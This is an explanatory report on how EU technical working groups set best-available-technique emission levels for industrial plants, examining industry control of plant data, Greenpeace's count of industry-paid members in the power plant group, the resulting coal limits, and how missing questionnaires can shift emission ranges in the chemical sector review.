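# Industry control of data and NGO participation in the EU working groups that set industrial emission standards

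## How the working groups set emission standards, and what NGOs object to

The European Union limits pollution from large industrial plants through standards that officials, companies and environmental organisations draw up together in technical working groups, one for each industry. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a Brussels-based federation of NGOs, leads the environmental side. In *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024), it complained that the groups depend on the good will of plant operators for data, that industry has more than its share of seats, and that there is no clear procedure for checking a company's claim that information is confidential.

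### Techniques, ranges and permits

Under Directive 2010/75/EU, the Industrial Emissions Directive, a power station, steelworks or ceramics factory needs a permit, and the issuing authority must base the permit's conditions on best available techniques (BAT). These are the most effective techniques for preventing or reducing pollution that a sector can use under economically and technically viable conditions. The legal definition, which EU-BRITE's *FAQs* reproduce, defines each word separately. "Techniques" covers both the equipment in a plant and how the plant is designed, built, maintained, run and closed. "Available" means that the technique exists on a scale that the sector could adopt, considering its costs and advantages, though it need not come from inside the EU. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, and since 2024 the definition has expressly included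 human health and the climate.

A working group records its findings in a BAT reference document, or BREF. The BREF describes the techniques an industry uses, its plants' current emissions and consumption, the techniques the group considered, and emerging techniques. One chapter, the BAT conclusions, becomes EU law, and permit authorities must use it.

The most important numbers for a plant are the emission levels (BAT-AELs). Each is the range of emissions that plants achieve with BAT in normal operation, averaged over a stated period. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012), usually cited as Decision 2012/119/EU, is the rulebook for the whole process. In its invented example for organic vapours, the range is 10–20 milligrams of carbon per cubic metre of waste gas for new installations and 20–30 for existing ones, both as daily averages. BAT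 conclusions can also contain performance levels (BAT-AEPLs), which are equivalent ranges for quantities such as the energy or water used per tonne of product.

The upper end of an emission range normally caps what a permit may allow, so a difference of a few milligrams there can determine whether a whole group of plants has to invest. Suppose an existing factory in the Commission's example emits 28 milligrams. With a range of 20–30, the operator can leave the plant as it is. If the working group had set the upper end at 25, the operator would have to cut emissions, generally within four years of the new conclusions, according to the account of Germany's draft law in *Industrial Emissions Directive 2.0* (Tavakoli, 2026).

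The lower end of the range matters more since the 2024 revision of the directive, which obliges operators and authorities to consider the entire range and whether a given plant could meet the strictest achievable limit. The European Environmental Bureau welcomed that change but argued that wide ranges undermine it, and wanted working groups to avoid any range whose upper end is three or more times the lower. The groups derive both ends from measurements at reference plants, the installations whose reported data they use. The dispute over chemical plants illustrates how they do this.

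The system dates from a 1996 directive on integrated pollution prevention and control (IPPC). A year later the Commission set up an office in Seville to run the exchange of information between governments, industry and NGOs, and people in the field still call the whole procedure the Seville process. The Industrial Emissions Directive replaced the 1996 directive as the legal basis in 2010. A 2024 revision widened its scope, and the European IPPC Bureau, as the office was then called, became the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions (EU-BRITE). The directive covers about 75,000 installations, according to EU-BRITE's *About us*. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to write the revision into national law, and in September 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against all 27 for delay, according to *Bruselas abre expediente a los 27 por retrasar las normas de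 emisiones* (M.G., 2026).

### Who sits in a working group

Article 13 of the directive requires the Commission to organise an exchange of information among member states, the industries concerned, environmental NGOs and the Commission itself, and working group members are drawn from these four groups. Member states tend to send people who write permits or inspect plants. Industry sends experts from operators and their trade associations, and sometimes from the firms that make pollution-control equipment. The Commission's side includes the Seville bureau, which chairs the meetings and drafts the text. Staff of the European Chemicals Agency now also attend. According to EU-BRITE's *More information on the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation*, a group normally has more than 100 experts and works for several years, and the bureau had issued 34 BREFs by June 2024.

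Membership carries duties. The European Commission's Decision lists ten, and several concern data. Members must:

- actively collect technical and economic information, including emission and consumption figures from plants in the sector or country they represent;
- check the quality of those data, in particular the completed plant questionnaires, before submitting them;
- share the data with the other members, with a possible exception for confidential business information and for information that is sensitive under competition law;
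- answer the bureau's requests for more information or clarification.

The remaining duties include commenting on drafts by the deadline and taking an active part in meetings. All ten duties apply equally to a cement company's engineer and an NGO's single delegate, but only the engineer can get measurements directly from the plant.

The Decision makes each member the "first level controller" of the information they submit, and the bureau's drafting officer the second. The bureau must verify and analyse the information independently. Site visits can help, and interested members may join them where possible, but the Decision does not provide for routine outside audits of the questionnaires.

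### One review from start to finish

The Commission decides when a review begins, taking into account the opinion of the Forum, a standing body of member states, industry associations and NGOs. The Forum advises on the work programme and later on each finished BREF. Its members nominate the experts for the working group, and European trade associations may coordinate the industry nominations. The bureau then activates the group and asks members for their "wishes", the changes they want to the existing BREF, with reasons and any supporting documents. The group for iron and steel reached this stage on 6 March 2026, according to EU-BRITE's *News*.

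The kick-off meeting takes place about three months later. The bureau turns the wishes into proposals and circulates them at least four weeks before the meeting. The group then settles the scope of the review, the data to collect, the design of the questionnaire, who will deliver what, and how to treat confidential information. These choices limit what is possible later. The Decision allows a numerical level only where the quantity and quality of the plant data provide a sound basis for one, so a pollutant that the questionnaire omits is unlikely to get a limit. More than 80 people attended the kick-off meeting on battery factories in June 2026.

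The group then has roughly six months to gather information. Operators fill in the questionnaires separately for each plant, since averages over several plants are usually of little use for setting levels. Member states, NGOs and equipment makers can also submit material. Everything except confidential information goes onto BATIS, a web platform open only to bureau staff and members of the Forum and working groups. The bureau can ask for clarifications, visit plants or approach people outside the group to fill gaps. It also decides what is usable and disregards forms that are largely incomplete or full of errors.

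The bureau uses this material to write a first draft, which includes proposed BAT conclusions if it is revising an existing BREF. Members have at least eight weeks to comment, and longer over holidays. For example, EU-BRITE recorded at the time that the bureau issued a draft on waste gas from chemical plants on 29 November 2019 and took comments until 28 February 2020. Members classify their comments as major or minor, and the bureau must explain how it handled each major one. A new or much enlarged BREF generally goes through a second draft.

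The working group settles the text of the BAT conclusions, range by range, at a final meeting that can last a week. The meeting on surface treatment of metals and plastics ran from 28 September to 2 October 2026 and had 92 participants. EU-BRITE (2026) counted more than 130 experts at the February 2026 ceramics meeting, which finalised the first conclusions under the revised directive.

The bureau seeks a consensus of the working group members present, who do not vote. Under the Decision, however, consensus "is not a prerequisite", and the bureau is responsible for reflecting the relevant available information in the BREF, so a proposal can go forward over objections. The Decision does not define consensus for a meeting of a hundred people. The European Environmental Bureau wanted it to mean agreement between the interest groups, not a "number-counting exercise" among the delegates.

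Members who still disagree can ask for a split view, a reasoned dissent that the bureau prints in the BREF under the names of the governments, associations or NGOs behind it. It must rest on information that the bureau had when it drafted the conclusions or received during the comment period for that draft. The dissenter must also support it with technical or economic data, or with data on side effects such as higher energy use. The bureau judges whether the rationale is valid. A split view does not change the range, but it shows the Forum and the governments that someone contested it. An NGO can base a split view on data that others have submitted, but only if it has seen them.

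The bureau next circulates a final draft for a short round of comments, then sends the updated text to the Forum at least eight weeks before the Forum meets. The same three outside parties sit on the Forum: governments, industry and NGOs. Industry and NGOs take part through organisations with "an acceptable degree of European representation", as the European Commission decision that set up the Forum puts it. The Forum can ask for a clearer text or a more accurate account of a split view, among other things. The Commission must publish the Forum's opinion and take it into account, but need not follow it.

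The Commission then submits the BAT conclusions to a committee of member state representatives, which votes by qualified majority. This is the first vote in the process, and neither industry nor NGOs have a seat on the committee. If the committee approves the conclusions, the Commission adopts them and publishes them in the EU's Official Journal.

Under the 2012 timetable, a review with one draft should reach its final draft in 24 to 29 months, and a review with two drafts in up to 39 months. Envirotech Online reported that the 2024 revision limits the exchange of information to four years and calls for the Forum's opinion within six months of the final meeting. The European Environmental Bureau calculated that an average of 12.2 years passes between the date of the plant data and the date when plants have to apply the conclusions, so a new legal limit may describe what good plants could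 do more than a decade earlier.

The member state committee approved an amendment to the rulebook, Decision 2012/119/EU, on 13 July 2026, according to EU-BRITE (2026). Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a Norwegian summary of EU legislation, lists changes including the four-year ceiling, a formal role for the EU's chemicals and environment agencies, and stronger rules on confidential information. The Norwegian ministry's note of 2 October 2026 still described the text as a draft.

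### Three complaints, and how to test them

*Science at the heart of EU Policy*, by the Commission's EU-BRITE, describes the process as "participatory, rigorous and transparent" and credits it with making consensus possible for the sectors with the greatest environmental impact. Eurelectric, which represents power companies, attributed the directive's success partly to emission levels that plants can technically and economically achieve and that keep competition fair across the EU (*Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive & Targeted Stakeholder Survey*, 2019). Before the 2024 revision, however, EU-BRITE named "more transparent access to environmental information" as an area for improvement.

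NGOs make three complaints, and each could be true without the others.

The first objection is that operators control the data. The European Environmental Bureau wrote that the exchange is vulnerable to the good will of operators, who may or may not return a questionnaire. In the same paper, it noted that operators must already send their authorities, at least once a year, the data needed to check compliance with their permits. A government could therefore, in principle, supply many of the emissions figures itself. The complaint is probably stronger for costs and for detailed data on energy and water use. Good evidence for it would be a well-performing plant that is missing from the data because its operator declined to take part, or a proposed level that changed after someone produced figures from another source. The complaint would be much weaker if authorities or the bureau regularly obtained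 the data without the operators' help, or if independent measurements matched the questionnaires.

It is easier to check whether industry outnumbers everyone else, because the check starts with a list of names. The list has to show each person's employer, since some experts represent a government while working for a regulated company. The European Environmental Bureau said the delegations of Czechia, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain to the ceramics review included people from the industry. The best-documented count is of the 352-member group for power plants.

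Holding a majority of seats does not by itself prove that industry has more influence. The groups do not vote, so fifty industry experts formally have no more power than five, and a sector with many different processes has a legitimate reason to send many engineers. Meeting records would suggest that numbers matter if they showed the bureau loosening a proposal after repeated objections that brought no new data. Records of the bureau keeping a strict level despite opposition from most participants would suggest the opposite, as would cases where equipment makers openly contradicted the operators. The EEB suspects that equipment makers rarely do so, because the operators are their customers, and it has asked for closed sessions in which suppliers could speak without operators present.

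Finally, NGOs complain that companies overuse confidentiality. The Commission's 2012 Decision describes confidential business information as "generally not an issue" because the exchange concentrates on emission data, which are public under EU law. It allowed for exceptions such as costs and production volumes, asked companies to justify each claim, and let the bureau combine or anonymise figures before publishing them. But the exchange also collects data on energy, water and materials, and the 2024 revision of the law makes performance levels for these binding, which gives operators more reason to keep the data confidential. The revision also added a rule on access to confidential data, prompted by disputes like the one over steel processing. The EEB objects that the law still does not define confidential business information or specify who checks a claim.

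Outsiders cannot inspect a figure that a company withholds as confidential, so they have to judge the confidentiality claim on indirect evidence. The claim fails if the company prints the same figure in its own environmental report or an authority has published it with the permit. Claiming confidentiality for a whole questionnaire without giving a reason for any single item also counts as overuse. A claim is more credible if a competitor could use the figure to work out what a plant produces or what it costs to run.

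## Power plants: counting the industry employees in the working group

The 352-member group for power plants was revising the BREF for large combustion plants, which covers plants that burn fuel with a thermal input of 50 megawatts or more. In March 2015, three months before the group's final meeting, Greenpeace published *Smoke & Mirrors* (Myllyvirta, 2015), which counted the members by employer. It found that 183 of them, or 52%, worked for the industries that the new limits would cover or for those industries' associations. Greenpeace updated the report on 15 April because the Seville bureau had revised its draft limits two weeks earlier.

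Coal-fired power stations were then Europe's largest source of sulphur dioxide and mercury. In research commissioned by Greenpeace, the University of Stuttgart estimated that pollution from the EU's coal plants caused 22,300 premature deaths in 2010.

### Who held the seats

Of the 352 members, 137 openly represented industry and eight represented environmental NGOs. Myllyvirta checked the employers of the 172 people on the member states' delegations and counted 46 who worked for a regulated company or an interest group representing such companies. Greenpeace added these 46 to the 137 to get its industry total.

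| Delegation | Members | Industry-paid, by Greenpeace's count |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 137 | 137 |
| Member states | 172 | 46 |
| European Commission | 25 | 0 |
| Non-member countries | 10 | 0 |
| Environmental NGOs | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 352 | 183 |

Greece and Croatia sent only delegates from industry. Six of Greece's seven came from the Public Power Corporation, which ran some of the EU's dirtiest power stations burning lignite, a soft brown coal. The seventh came from Hellenic Petroleum. Two of Croatia's six worked for the power company HEP and four came from the Croatian Chamber of Commerce. Eight of Spain's twelve delegates worked for industry, including the coal plant operators Endesa and Iberdrola. Five of the UK's nine came from E.ON, RWE, EDF and the Stanlow oil refinery. Half of the 28 member states, including Germany, France and Sweden, had no delegate whom Greenpeace counted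 as industry-paid.

Greenpeace's tables are inconsistent about whether Hungary had one industry employee or two, but the totals otherwise add up. The industry majority is narrow and depends on how a few people are classified. Four of the people counted as industry employees for Croatia work for a chamber of commerce, which represents business in general. Without them, the industry total falls to 179, or 51%, and reclassifying three more people would bring it to exactly half.

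Greenpeace also treated all 137 formal industry members as employees of polluting industries, though some may have worked for companies that make pollution-control equipment and gain from strict limits. Not everyone on the industry side had a stake in coal. The European Commission's *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for Large Combustion Plants* also covers biomass, oil, natural gas, by-products of the chemical and steel industries, and some waste, so the count gives an engineer from a gas plant the same weight as a lignite operator.

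These doubts affect the 52% headline figure more than the rest of the count. Industry had 17 formal members for every NGO member, and several governments had given most or all of their technical representation to companies with a financial interest in the result.

### What the governments asked for

Greenpeace also read the comments that government delegates had submitted on the first draft of the BREF, which the bureau issued in 2013. Some matched industry comments word for word. An official from Spain's environment ministry and another from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency argued for weaker emission limits in a passage identical to one from Eurelectric, the power companies' association. A German delegate from the Bavarian Environment Agency asked for weaker limits on nitrogen oxides from lignite plants, using the same comment as several industry representatives. A UK Environment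 Agency official argued that certain energy efficiency techniques cost too much, in a comment identical to ones from Eurelectric and RWE.

All four were public officials, so none of them is among the 46. Ireland and Germany had no industry-paid delegates. The identical comments are therefore evidence of influence that a count of seats does not capture. They are weaker evidence of how that influence worked, because an official may adopt a trade association's paragraph after checking it and agreeing with it, or may paste it in unread. Myllyvirta described the practice as regular but gave only these examples, without totals for the comments that matched and those that did not.

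Outsiders cannot easily do the full comparison because members exchange their comments on a closed platform. The European Environmental Bureau has asked the Commission to publish the comments with the name of the member state, but not the name of the individual expert.

Myllyvirta then sorted the comments by whether they would weaken or strengthen the limits. Poland, the Czech Republic, Greece, Germany, France, the UK and Spain made the great majority of the requests for weaker limits. Only Sweden, the Netherlands and Austria consistently argued for stricter limits or defended the proposed ones. Five of the seven delegations that sought weaker limits had an industry-paid delegate, but none of these three did.

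Dependence on coal could explain the association between industry seats and government positions. A government whose electricity comes from coal has its own reasons to resist the cost of new equipment, and it has a large power company to turn to when it needs an expert. Germany opposed stricter sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide limits for lignite plants with no power company employees in its delegation. Croatia, whose delegation came entirely from industry, is not among the seven.

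Official UK documents show in more detail how companies could shape a national position. Unearthed, Greenpeace's news site, obtained them through a freedom of information request and reported on them in its *Energy Files*. In 2013 the UK had its own working group to comment on the draft, and six of its eight members came from energy companies or trade associations. The other two came from the environment ministry (Defra) and the Environment Agency. According to Unearthed, the industry members wrote large parts of the UK's proposed revisions.

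Lesley James of Friends of the Earth withdrew her organisation from the UK group because she could not trust how it produced its papers. "Industry was writing a number of them, with our presence being emphasised," she told Unearthed. The official who chaired a meeting of UK stakeholders replied to such concerns that people's affiliations were not that important, as long as the outcome was "a consensus of opinion within the UK". Smith (2015) reported in *Draft EU air quality rules weaker than China's* that a UK official had also dismissed tougher mercury limits as "not cost beneficial", relying on an industry-led investigation.

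This is better evidence of influence than the seat count because it identifies a step at which a company's assessment became a government's position. But it covers only one country, and Unearthed, which selected the documents, belongs to a party in the dispute. Unearthed did concede the main argument in the government's favour, that industry employees have the technical knowledge needed to understand and refine such rules.

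Companies argued mainly about cost and practicability. A Polish energy lobby group estimated the cost to Poland's power sector at almost €5 billion. At the UK meeting, EDF's representative suggested removing certain plants from the BREF's scope, and Tata Steel's representative complained that the draft was incoherent and that the industry had no confidence in its author. The UK government was also concerned about cost and asked for a subgroup on economics. That August, Neslen (2015) reported on leaked documents in which the UK pressed for EU air pollution laws to be weakened, arguing that they would otherwise close coal mines, cost many jobs and force the country to import coal.

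The companies did not all want the same thing, however. Documents obtained by Greenpeace show that E.ON had complained to the UK regulator about competitors. E.ON had already paid for pollution controls at its UK plant and said other operators were gaining an unfair advantage by dropping similar investments. A company that has already bought the equipment can benefit from a limit that forces its rivals to buy it too. Greenpeace counted E.ON's two delegates in the same group as the operators E.ON had complained about.

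### How far a seat could carry a company's view

The membership list shows who could read the documents, comment on drafts and attend meetings, but not who travelled to Seville in June 2015 or who spoke there. The group takes no votes, so the 183 industry employees could not simply outvote the other 169 members.

On 20 October 2016, more than a year after the working group's final meeting, the Forum gave its opinion on the result. The member state committee, on which industry has no seats, then voted for the BAT conclusions, and the Commission adopted them on 31 July 2017.

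Myllyvirta nevertheless considered the working group one of the most important bodies in the process, because a proposal it rejects is unlikely to reappear in the Commission's final decision. The later vote is also a weaker safeguard if governments depend on the same advisers throughout. A ministry that relied on a power company's engineer to write its comments in 2013 may have had nobody else to ask before the committee voted in 2017. The membership list does not show whether that happened. Finding out would require the briefing papers of a government such as Greece's, whose entire delegation came from two energy companies.

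The Commission's defence on record from this period concerned its advisory groups in general and did not address the power plant group. The European Parliament had frozen the advisory groups' budget in 2011 and again in 2014, demanding less industry dominance and more openness. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Industry-dominated advice ensures Commission plans on coal weaker than China's* quotes the Commission's answer that its existing rules offered "a sound and coherent framework" and that it had made significant progress in applying them. In the same document, the Commission accepted that unbalanced representation could be "a considerable risk to the democratic quality of EU decision making". Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought the progress was far from significant.

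### Whether the coal limits became weaker

If the number of industry employees in the working group had decided the outcome, one would expect the limits to have loosened during the review. The figures below are the upper ends of the emission ranges, given as yearly averages in milligrams per cubic metre of waste gas at standard temperature and pressure (mg/Nm³).

According to Smith, the proposed ceiling for nitrogen oxides was 180 mg/Nm³ at large existing plants and 100 at new ones before the bureau revised its draft in April 2015. The April draft lowered the ceiling to 150 for existing plants burning hard coal and 85 for new plants, but kept it at 180 for existing lignite plants. For sulphur dioxide, it allowed 130 at existing plants and 75 at new ones. In *New draft EU air pollution limits weaker than in China*, the environmental group AirClim saw no improvement in the sulphur dioxide limits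 since the draft of June 2013. It did not report that they had become weaker, which a critic of the draft would probably have mentioned.

Greenpeace (2015) tabulated the April draft by plant size, so the draft can be compared with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1442* (2017). The table gives the upper ends for large existing plants (300 megawatts or more) and the levels that Greenpeace wanted.

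| Pollutant | April 2015 draft | Adopted in 2017 | Greenpeace's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, mg/Nm³ | 130 | 130 | below 35 |
| Nitrogen oxides, hard coal, mg/Nm³ | 150 | 150 | below 50 |
| Nitrogen oxides, lignite, mg/Nm³ | 180 | 175 | below 50 |
| Dust, plants of 300–1,000 MW, mg/Nm³ | 15 | 12 | below 3 |
| Dust, plants of 1,000 MW or more, mg/Nm³ | 10 | 8 | below 3 |
| Mercury, hard coal, µg/Nm³ | 4 | 4 | below 1 |
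| Mercury, lignite, µg/Nm³ | 10 | 7 | below 1 |

The adopted figures are for boilers that burn pulverised coal, the usual type in large power stations. The ceiling of 12 for dust applies to plants already running by January 2014. Between the draft and the final text, four of the seven ceilings in the table fell and none rose. At smaller existing plants, the ceilings for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury stayed the same, while the dust ceiling fell from 20 to 18 for plants below 100 megawatts and from 20 to 14 for those between 100 and 300 megawatts.

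Sulphur dioxide from small plants may be an exception if one goes back to 2013. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that that year's draft had a range of 150–200 mg/Nm³ for coal plants of 50–100 megawatts. The adopted range is also 150–200 for new plants of that size, but 150–360 for existing ones, and the 360 ceiling was already in the April 2015 draft. The bureau had therefore nearly doubled the ceiling for existing plants by 2015 if the 2013 range covered them too, but had changed nothing if that range was for new plants only.

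The adopted text also has looser rules for some plants. The yearly levels do not apply to existing plants that run for less than 1,500 hours a year. Fluidised-bed boilers, which burn coal in a bed of hot particles kept in motion by air, have a higher sulphur dioxide ceiling of 180 mg/Nm³. Large plants designed to burn local lignite are exempt from the normal sulphur dioxide levels if the operator can demonstrate that the plant cannot meet them for technical and economic reasons. If an exempt plant has existing desulphurisation equipment, its ceiling is 3% of the sulphur dioxide concentration in the untreated gas, up to 320 mg/Nm³. For example, if the untreated gas contains 8,000 mg/Nm³, the plant may emit 240 mg/Nm³ instead of 130.

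The delegations from the Czech Republic, Poland, Greece, Bulgaria, Spain and Estonia had asked for leniency of this kind. But Myllyvirta wrote that they wanted "even weaker" limits for plants burning very dirty coal, which implies that the 2013 draft was already lenient towards those plants. So the exception in the final text, though a large concession to lignite, is not proof that the delegations' comments produced it.

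Several other requests failed. Italy had asked for a higher ceiling on nitrogen oxides, and France for weaker nitrogen oxide limits at new plants. In April 2015 the bureau made both stricter. Spain and Poland wanted to remove the mercury limits, and Greece wanted weaker ones for lignite. The limits stayed, and the one for large existing lignite plants became stricter. Greenpeace's report probably did not prompt the April changes, since it had appeared only about a month earlier.

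Keeping the mercury limits was only a small defeat for operators, however. Myllyvirta estimated that 85% of the EU's coal plants already met the draft limits. The nitrogen oxide ceiling would also have let many plants avoid installing selective catalytic reduction, the most effective way of removing these gases. According to Unearthed's *Large combustion plants ‘BREF’ standards*, the draft's yearly ceiling of 180 mg/Nm³ was slightly stricter than the directive's limit of 200, but some of the other proposed levels allowed as much pollution as existing law.

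### The gap between the ceiling and the cleanest plants

Greenpeace's argument is strongest on sulphur dioxide. The final text set a ceiling of 130 mg/Nm³ for large existing plants, while Myllyvirta put emissions from the best EU plants at 20 to 60 mg/Nm³. France, Poland, the Czech Republic and Greece had opposed stricter sulphur dioxide limits for all coal plants, and the ceiling never became stricter.

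Myllyvirta estimated plants' emissions from public data, without relying on the working group's questionnaires. Operators report their yearly emissions to a public EU register, and burning coal produces a nearly constant volume of waste gas, about 3,563 cubic metres per tonne of carbon dioxide. A plant that reports 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide has therefore released about 17.8 billion cubic metres of gas. If it also reports 700 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, its average concentration is about 39 mg/Nm³. A ceiling of 130 mg/Nm³ would let the same plant emit about 2,300 tonnes. Myllyvirta calculated averages for 2010–2012 and found plants in Italy, Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany far below the proposed ceiling.

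The calculation is relevant to the complaint that operators control the data. An NGO could use public figures to roughly check the bureau's proposals for the main pollutants from a chimney, but it could not check the figures themselves, which still came from the operators. Greenpeace removed one Italian plant from its mercury charts because it doubted the reported data.

The adopted range for large existing plants is 10 to 130 mg/Nm³, so the bureau evidently accepted that very low emissions were possible. Greenpeace and the working group disagreed about which end of the range should count. Greenpeace modelled what best available techniques would achieve using values at or near the bottom of the ranges, including 10 mg/Nm³ of sulphur dioxide for large plants, but the permit limit normally depends on the top.

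Operators can reply that emissions depend on the fuel as well as the equipment. Under the adopted text, a plant can reach the bottom of the sulphur dioxide range by combining low-sulphur fuel with the most advanced scrubbers, which wash the gas out of the smoke. Myllyvirta's calculation gives the concentration leaving the chimney but not how much sulphur was in the coal. A plant that burns high-sulphur lignite from a nearby mine may have equally good equipment and still emit more. Chinese limits weaken this argument but do not refute it. China had required existing plants in its main economic regions to keep sulphur dioxide below 50 mg/Nm³, measured hourly. Myllyvirta put the capacity of those plants at more than 200 gigawatts, more than the EU's entire coal fleet.

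EEB (2019) took a position between the two ends of the range, arguing that the levels for new plants were also true BAT for existing plants. This would have set the sulphur dioxide ceiling for large plants at 75 instead of 130. EEB was willing to consider temporary exceptions from 2020 for certain lignite plants if they closed by 2024, or if they closed by 2030 and compensated for the harm to health and the environment until they did. An old plant that could not comply would then need an individual exception with an end date, and the ceiling for other plants would not be raised to accommodate it. That seems the more persuasive way to treat a few unusual plants, but it is harder to defend if a large part of the fleet would need the exception.

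The drafts do not show that industry pressure caused the high ceiling. Apart from the uncertain case of small plants, the known limits stayed the same or became stricter. Companies and their allies may still have prevented even stricter limits. They may also have influenced the ranges before 2013, when operators supplied the measurements the bureau used to work out its first ranges, but a comparison that begins with the first draft cannot detect this.

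Operators did benefit from delay. Greenpeace had expected the Commission to adopt the conclusions in January 2016, with existing plants complying by January 2020. The Commission adopted them 18 months later than that, which moved compliance to 2021, and Poland later challenged them in court. The extra year and a half of emissions from the whole fleet was harmful, but the delay alone is not evidence that industry arranged it.

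### Public servants at the head of each delegation

Greenpeace wanted governments to exclude anyone on the payroll of an industry that the directive covers. According to the European Environmental Bureau, the Commission demanded at the Forum meeting of 27 November 2018 that only public servants lead the member states' delegations. It did not clearly demand that governments exclude operators' employees.

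Such a rule would have changed the 2015 list very little. Only the Greek and Croatian delegations consisted entirely of people whom Greenpeace counted as industry-paid, and replacing one member of each with a public servant would have reduced the industry total from 183 to 181. A delegation leader from the ministry could make more difference by refusing to submit a company's comment as the national position. But the officials from Spain, Ireland, Bavaria and the UK whose comments matched industry's were already public servants.

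Governments continued to include people from the regulated industry in working groups after 2018. In 2024 the European Environmental Bureau listed recent examples. Besides the six countries in the ceramics group, it named Czechia, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain in the group for large-volume inorganic chemicals, and Italy and Spain in the group for surface treatment of metals and plastics. Greenpeace had counted industry-paid delegates from all seven of these countries in 2015.

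Greece and Croatia are not on the 2024 list. They may have changed their practice, or they may equally have sent nobody to these particular groups, since the EEB was giving examples and the industries were different. The EEB gave no headcounts, so its list cannot show whether industry's share of the government seats has fallen. The EEB still referred to Greenpeace's report on power plants for the scale of the problem.

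The EEB wants a full ban on operators' employees in government delegations, with exemptions for research institutes, such as VITO in Belgium and Ökopol in Germany, and for consultants who also advise governments and NGOs. The exemptions would partly answer the UK's argument about expertise, because a ministry without its own combustion engineers could hire one who does not work for a power company. The ban would have much less effect on the balance of numbers. Without the 46 industry-paid delegates, the power plant group would have had 306 members, and 137 of them, or 45%, would still have represented industry.

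## Chemical plants: how operators' measurements become emission levels

The comparison of power plant drafts could start only with the bureau's first draft, after operators had supplied their measurements. The review of waste gases from chemical plants (WGC) makes it possible to examine that earlier stage. The Commission opened the exchange of information in September 2016, according to *Best Available Techniques (BAT) for Waste Gas Cleaning of the Chemical Sector* (2017), a study published by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. The working group concluded 58 months later, on 2 July 2021. The timetable in the 2012 rulebook, Decision 2012/119/EU, has at most 35 months between a group's activation and its final meeting.

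*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2427* of 6 December 2022 made the conclusions law. Existing plants have until December 2026 to comply, more than ten years after the review began.

According to the European Commission's *Common Waste Gas Management and Treatment Systems in the Chemical Sector*, the BREF covers "channelled" emissions, which leave through a stack, and "diffuse" emissions, which escape from leaking equipment, tank vents and bulk storage. Shortly after the final meeting, the EEB's *New EU environmental standards for chemical industry fall short of Green Deal* cited a Commission estimate that the new standards would affect the emissions of around 5,000 installations.

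### Choosing the plants

Under the rulebook, the kick-off meeting agrees how to distribute the questionnaire and how to make sure that the data represent the industry, but no single party is responsible for choosing the reference plants. Member states appear to submit lists of these plants, since the European Environmental Bureau's 2024 proposals ask governments to attach the last three years of compliance reports to them. Trade associations can bring in plants too, because every working group member has a duty to collect data from the sector or country it represents.

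The European Commission wanted the best-performing installations to explain in detail how they achieve their results. It also wanted data from ordinary plants, because one chapter of the BREF describes the industry's current emissions, good and bad. The data therefore include plants that are not among the best performers, and the group has to decide later which plants should influence the range.

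The European Environmental Bureau calls the selection of reference plants "random" and would admit only installations that already comply with any national rules and with the existing BAT conclusions, taking into account a politically agreed "improvement factor" of perhaps 15–25%. This would speed up the work and stop poor performers from pulling the range upwards. But the range is supposed to reflect differences in plant design, size and product quality. If the group sees only the best results, it may be unable to tell whether other plants perform worse because they are run carelessly or because their process is more difficult.

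Under either approach, the operator can choose not to reply. The rulebook lists duties for members of the working group but none for the companies that receive the questionnaire. A trade association or a permitting authority can encourage companies it deals with to answer, but an NGO has no such relationship with a plant.

Governments can reduce this dependence by contributing their own research. Germany's environment ministry funded the study that Umweltbundesamt published on waste gas cleaning in the German chemical sector. The Ökopol institute completed it in November 2016, two months after the exchange of information began. Smaller countries may have neither the money for such a study nor enough chemical plants to justify it.

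### What the operator reports, and who checks it

Under the European Commission's rulebook, operators should give the bureau the concentration at the top of the stack, the flow of waste gas, the conditions to which the measurement refers, the treatment technique, and the quantity of each pollutant before and after treatment. They should indicate whether the figures include start-ups, leaks or breakdowns, because emission levels describe only normal operation. They should also report anything that forced them to bypass the treatment equipment.

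These details change what a measurement means. Suppose the stack measurements at two plants both show 10 mg/Nm³ of a solvent. If the untreated gas contains 1,000 mg/Nm³ at the first plant and 20 mg/Nm³ at the second, the first removes 99% of the solvent and the second removes half. Only the first demonstrates a highly effective technique. An authority needs the stack measurement to check compliance with a permit, but it may never have asked for the concentration before treatment, in which case the operator is the only source.

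Everyone in the group can check a submitted questionnaire on BATIS, the shared web platform, not just the bureau and the member who submitted it. An NGO or a rival company can therefore question an odd figure. Readers can spot a wrong unit, a missing averaging period or a treatment system that appears to add pollution. They are much less likely to spot an instrument that reads too low, or an operator that chose to report on its cleanest production line.

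A government delegate is better placed to find such problems, because the authorities at home should have the plant's permit and monitoring results. But if industry lobbyists speak for the government, the industry that supplied the data may also be checking it. The EEB complained that lobbyists had spoken for Portugal in the WGC review, and that the group had derived standards from data that industry considered confidential. It did not identify any emission level that the lobbyists' involvement had affected.

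### From a list of measurements to a range

Under the rulebook, the bureau and the working group base the lower end of a range on the performance of the plant or plants that achieve the best environmental result with BAT in normal operation. They may reject that result, for instance because a plant that does best on one pollutant does badly on another, but the BREF must then explain why.

For the upper end, the rulebook's only instruction is to consider "the range of performance associated with the application of the BAT" in normal operation. It does not give a formula or specify how many plants should be able to meet the limit. The group may also round the values to allow for measurement uncertainty or different monitoring methods.

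An invented example shows how much the result can depend on who replies. Ten plants use the same technique and emit 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 mg/Nm³ of a pollutant. The range is assumed to run from the lowest value to the 80th percentile. Under the "nearest rank" method, the percentile's position in the list is 0.8 times the number of plants, rounded up to a whole number. With ten plants this is the eighth value, 14, so the range is 2–14 mg/Nm³.

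If the two cleanest plants return no questionnaire, eight values remain. 0.8 × 8 is 6.4, which rounds up to 7, and the seventh remaining value is 20. The range becomes 4–20, although no plant has changed its emissions.

| Plants missing from the invented data | Range under the invented rule, mg/Nm³ |
|---|---|
| None | 2–14 |
| The plant at 2 | 3–20 |
| The plants at 2 and 3 | 4–20 |
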